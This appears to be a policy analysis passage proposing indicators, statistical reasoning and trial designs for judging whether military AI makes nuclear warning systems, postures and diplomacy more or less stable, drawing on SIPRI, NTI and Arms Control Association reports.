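An analyst can use a list of indicators to watch for signs of AI's effect on how governments behave. A government that fears its weapons are vulnerable, or trusts its warning software too much, will probably change its behavior well before any war. Counting nuclear wars can't reveal AI's net effect, because even a halved risk could take decades to show.

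| Indicator | Who can see it | Stabilising direction | How fast it moves | What else could explain a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms that reach senior officials | The military concerned; mostly secret | Fewer, with no more missed launches | Years | New sensors, crises, new rules for calling conferences |
| Published tests of warning software | Anyone | Fewer misses and false alarms | Months | Easier test cases |
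| Launch on warning | Rivals, in part; the plans are secret | Less reliance on it | Years | Vulnerable silos, new radars |
| Delegated launch authority | A few officials; secret | Less of it | Hours in a crisis | Fear of an attack on leaders |
| Dispersal of mobile launchers | Anyone with satellite images | Fewer unannounced dispersals | Hours or days | Exercises |
| Submarine patrols | Navies; outsiders see only ports | A steady rate | Weeks | Repairs, new submarines |
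| Warheads and launchers | Intelligence agencies; outsiders estimate | Cuts or slower growth | Years | Missile defences, expired treaties |
| Hotline use | The governments on the line; mostly secret | Earlier use in crises | Hours | More crises |
| Launch notifications | The governments that receive them | A larger share of launches notified | Days | Unrelated disputes |
| Talks on nuclear AI | Anyone, though the content is often secret | Regular meetings | Months | New leaders, unrelated disputes |
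| AI failure drills | The forces taking part; secret | Crews catch more errors and still accept good advice | Months | Easier drills |
| Independent reviews of nuclear systems | Governments; outsiders may see a summary | More states, with AI included | Years | A recent accident |

Some of these indicators are easy to misread. If leaders used a hotline in all five crises one year and in ten of twenty the next, they would have used it twice as often, but in only half of the crises, which is a worse sign. A high, steady rate of submarine patrols is reassuring, but a rival may see a sudden rise as preparation for war.

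Checking most of these indicators once a year is probably enough. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that the pace of AI progress matters less than how fast militaries can absorb it, which is slowly. The release of a more capable model is therefore little evidence, by itself, of a change in nuclear forces. Hacking may be an exception, since an attacker can use a new model without retraining an army.

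### Warning and posture

The number of false alarms that reach senior officials would be the most direct measure of the false-alarm pathway, but NORAD has not released its counts since the mid-1980s. Outsiders therefore can't compare today's figure with the 2.7 threat assessment conferences a year in 1979 and 1980.

If AI halved a rate of 2.7 a year, even an official with full access would need about eight years of counts to be reasonably sure that the fall wasn't luck. Officers assessed possible threats at a lower level about 98 times a year, so a halving there would show within about three months. But it would mean less, because officers were already dismissing nearly all of those warnings.

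Published tests, such as the Space Force's test of its false-track filter, are easier to find but incomplete. A better result would include the number of real launches and come from a test designed by someone other than the developer.

Outsiders have to rely on doctrine, equipment and officers' remarks for evidence of launch on warning. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, SIPRI, October 2025) collects the public evidence.

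| State | Public evidence on launch on warning |
|---|---|
| United States | Has the option; officials call it "launch under attack", though missiles would leave before any warhead exploded |
| Russia | Outside analysts use both terms for its posture |
| China | The US government thinks it may be moving this way; a retired officer of its missile force said in 2020 that it could retaliate before warheads land |
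| India | Some analysts think it is building the capability; it has reportedly negotiated to buy long-range warning radars from Russia |

Su and colleagues note that nobody has yet directly linked AI to these efforts. The American and Russian postures also date from the Cold War, so only a change in them could be evidence about AI.

Governments talk publicly about delegated authority but keep the actual arrangements secret. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024). Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical", which leaves room for a change of mind. We can't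 tell from either statement whether human officers may launch on their own if the leadership is dead.

### Arsenals and diplomacy

Arsenals are moving in a destabilising direction. New START expired in February 2026, and in March President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal. In July China tested a missile over the Pacific, for only the third time since the 1980s.

None of this is good evidence about AI's effects, because these events reflect the general state of world politics. Perry World House blames the failure to extend New START mainly on Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's build-up. Macron's stated aim was to protect other European countries.

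The diplomatic signs are slightly better. On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement contained no steps to limit arsenals or manage the risks. Officials from the five nuclear-armed members of the NPT had also met in New York in the week of 5 October. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), published in November, reports that none of the five governments had described what they discussed.

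There is more contact between nuclear-armed states than a year ago, but no public sign that much of it concerns AI. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (September 2026) found that the nuclear-armed states had still not held sustained talks on human control.

The 1988 launch notification agreement between Washington and Moscow was still working in late 2025. Su and colleagues suggest new hotlines for incidents involving AI, which they think could be especially relevant for India and Pakistan. An outsider could see whether two governments had set one up, though governments seldom publish how often they use their hotlines.

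### Fail-safe reviews and failure drills

A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent check of whether nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that cover AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. The Initiative warns that these assumptions may no longer hold.

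The assumption about testing is perhaps the most fragile. If a developer updates a model every year and reviewers check it every five years, four out of five versions will enter service without a review. A major update should therefore prompt a new review, regardless of the schedule. Reviewers would also have to check models that summarise ordinary intelligence, not only those used in nuclear command.

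The United States carried out a fail-safe review in 2022, according to Su and colleagues, who want future reviews to consider failures of AI models and threats to information security. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes that US Strategic Command, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the National Nuclear Security Administration and two Pentagon policy offices work together. These bodies have access and expertise, but some of them also run the systems or set policy for them, so their work would not replace an independent review.

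The current signs are poor. The Nuclear Threat Initiative finds that frameworks for managing the risks of AI in nuclear systems are still missing. Britain's Ministry of Defence said in February 2025 that research into the risks of AI in sensitive applications was under way. That is a start, but it falls short of a review. A simple score would be how many of the nine nuclear-armed states have completed an independent review that covers AI and published its date and scope.

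Failure drills would test crews as well as software. During an exercise, instructors would switch off the AI or make it report an attack that wasn't happening, then record whether the crew noticed and how long it took. The AI should work correctly in some drills. Otherwise crews could score perfectly by ignoring it, and might then ignore a real warning.

### A state builds more mobile missiles

Suppose satellite images show that a state has increased its mobile launchers from 100 to 150 in three years. It may fear that AI will help a rival find its weapons, and want more of them to survive an attack. Or it may want to overwhelm missile defences, replace old missiles, threaten a new target or match a neighbour.

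It helps to ask which of its weapons a state thinks AI would expose. In May 2024 a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, argued for mobile land-based missiles because AI and better sensors might threaten US submarines. In 2018 Chinese researchers at Tsinghua University worried instead that better tracking would eventually threaten mobile launchers. A state with that fear might build more mobile launchers to compensate, or it might prefer silos or submarines. China's new silos are at least as consistent with that fear as more mobile launchers would be, but they are also consistent with several other motives.

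The analyst can weigh each observation by how much more likely it would be if fear of AI tracking were the main reason than if it were not. The same likelihood ratio applies to a missile warning. The percentages here are invented.

| Observation | If AI tracking is the main reason | If something else is | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger mobile force | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Decoys and irregular movements that would confuse tracking software | 60% | 20% | 3 |
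| Multiple warheads and devices for getting past missile defences | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |
| Internal plans that give AI tracking as the reason | 30% | 3% | 10 |

If the analyst starts by thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that AI tracking is the main reason for the build-up, the larger force alone raises that only to 27 per cent. The decoys then raise it to 53 per cent, and the multiple warheads lower it to 36 per cent. The internal plans would raise it to 85 per cent, but they are the evidence an outsider is least likely to get. A public speech blaming AI would be much weaker evidence, because governments like to blame rivals for their own build-ups.

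Analysts could dispute each ratio. For example, a state that expects few launchers to survive might put several warheads on each missile, so multiple warheads may not count against the AI explanation. The observations may also overlap. If the army ordered the decoys and the irregular movements together, an analyst who multiplied a separate ratio for each would count the same decision twice.

The date of the order could help show whether AI played a part. If the state ordered the launchers ten years ago, recent advances in AI can't have caused the order, although they may have caused a later increase. The state probably had several motives, so it is better to ask how many of the 50 extra launchers it would have built without AI than whether AI was the reason.

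Fear of tracking may also have little to do with AI. More radar satellites would expose launchers even if people examined every picture. AI's role is similarly doubtful in the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and one strike targeted an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile was nuclear. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a reason to use more AI so it can react faster. But Pakistan had so little time because of the missile's speed and target, and older guidance would not have given it longer.

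### How to avoid finding confirmation everywhere

With twelve indicators, at least one will usually seem to move. If each had a 10 per cent chance of a striking change in any year for reasons unrelated to AI, and the changes were independent, the chance of at least one would be 72 per cent. In most years, both pessimists and optimists could therefore find a change that seems to support their view.

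Events are easier to judge against a standard set in advance. Before the Shenzhen summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) described a significant outcome as a commitment by the leaders and clear directives to start dialogues among experts. The leaders made the commitment but published no steps for carrying it out, so as far as is publicly known, they met about half of that standard.

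An analyst could set a stricter threshold for what follows, for example that officials from all three countries meet at least twice by the end of 2027 and list AI on a published agenda. If they don't, the analyst should record a failure rather than look for other signs of progress. Likewise, before warning software enters service, its supporters and critics could each write down how many false alarms would change their minds.

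Comparing states that adopt AI with states that don't can filter out some of the changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose four states adopt AI warning software and, over five years, the share of their warheads on high alert rises by 6 percentage points, while the share in the five states that don't adopt it rises by 4. At most 2 of the 6 points would then look like an effect of AI.

Even that comparison could mislead in two ways. The states that adopt AI early may be those that already feared for their forces, and they might have raised alert levels anyway. A state that hasn't adopted AI may also raise its alert level because a rival has. The comparison would then understate AI's effect, because it would count that increase as background. The analyst should therefore also compare states whose rivals adopt AI with states whose rivals don't.

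All nine nuclear-armed states are investing in military AI, so a useful comparison looks at how states behave after a particular use of AI with a known date. For instance, in December 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States planned to test AI on sonar data to track Chinese submarines. If China changed its submarine patrols soon afterwards and Russia did not, AI would be a more plausible cause than if both had. But China was also adding to its forces for other reasons, so AI would not be the only plausible cause.

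### Trials that could supply the missing evidence

A military could learn more by testing its own warning crews than outsiders can from years of watching. Each crew would handle half its cases with AI and half without, in random order, so that differences in skill between crews would cancel out. The cases could be the disguised incidents from a replay test.

Crews would know when they had AI, but they need not be told which attacks were real within the scenario or when the software was wrong. The people scoring the decisions would not know whether a crew had used AI. Running the cases inside ordinary exercises, without telling crews which ones counted, would make it harder for them to behave well just for the test. They would still know that no missiles were coming, so the trial could not reproduce the fear of a real attack.

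The organisers of a trial would have to choose carefully what to count as success. A Federation of American Scientists roundtable led to a call for tests of how people and AI perform together, not just of the software. One panellist noted that delay can help calm a crisis because diplomacy takes time, so a trial that rewarded faster decisions could favour a more dangerous system. It would be better to measure how many false alarms are passed on, how many real attacks are missed, and how many minutes the leader has left to decide.

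A cheaper study would run new software alongside the existing warning system and hide its output from the officers. After a year, researchers would compare that output with the officers' decisions and with what actually happened. This uses real data and can't cause an alert. If possible threats arose as often as they did in 1979 and 1980, the study would cover about 98 of them in a year. Even if the software wrongly confirmed none of them, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. The study also wouldn't measure how officers would react to the software's advice.

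Militaries could also learn about the software's effects by introducing it in stages. A warning centre could give it to half its shifts, chosen at random, six months before the rest, and compare the two groups while they used the same satellites and faced the same crises. If every shift received the software in the week that a new satellite began work, nobody could later separate the software's effect from the satellite's.

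### What states could disclose safely

A government can publish a total without revealing how its sensors work. In 1980, during the Cold War, a US Senate report gave the number of conferences up to June of that year.

| Disclosure | What outsiders would learn | What the state could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly false alarms that reached senior officials | Whether the rate is changing | The sensors and places involved |
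| Real launches in a software test, with misses and false alarms | How much the test proves | The missiles missed and the features used |
| Nuclear functions that use AI | How far AI has spread | Suppliers, versions and network links |
| Date and scope of a fail-safe review | Whether reviewers examined AI | The weaknesses they found |

Publishing an exact miss rate might encourage an attacker, so a state could publish only that the rate was below some limit. It should be even more careful about publishing how well it can track other states' weapons, because accurate figures might reassure its own public but also frighten its rivals into keeping more missiles ready to launch.

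Su and colleagues propose national declarations on how each state uses AI in its nuclear forces. States would need a common list of functions to make these declarations comparable. In China, "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to software for command systems, whereas the American definition covers everything from warning to force management. Both governments could therefore truthfully deny using AI in nuclear command, control and communications but be ruling out different uses.

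The Federation of American Scientists offers a possible list of eight functions: research, monitoring, decision-making, planning, communications, maintenance, managing forces and directing them. A state could say yes or no to whether it uses AI for each, and update its answers every year. Rivals could not verify a "no", but they could compare it with contracts, budgets and officers' speeches. Researchers could also compare false alarms and alert levels before and after an answer changed from "no" to "yes".
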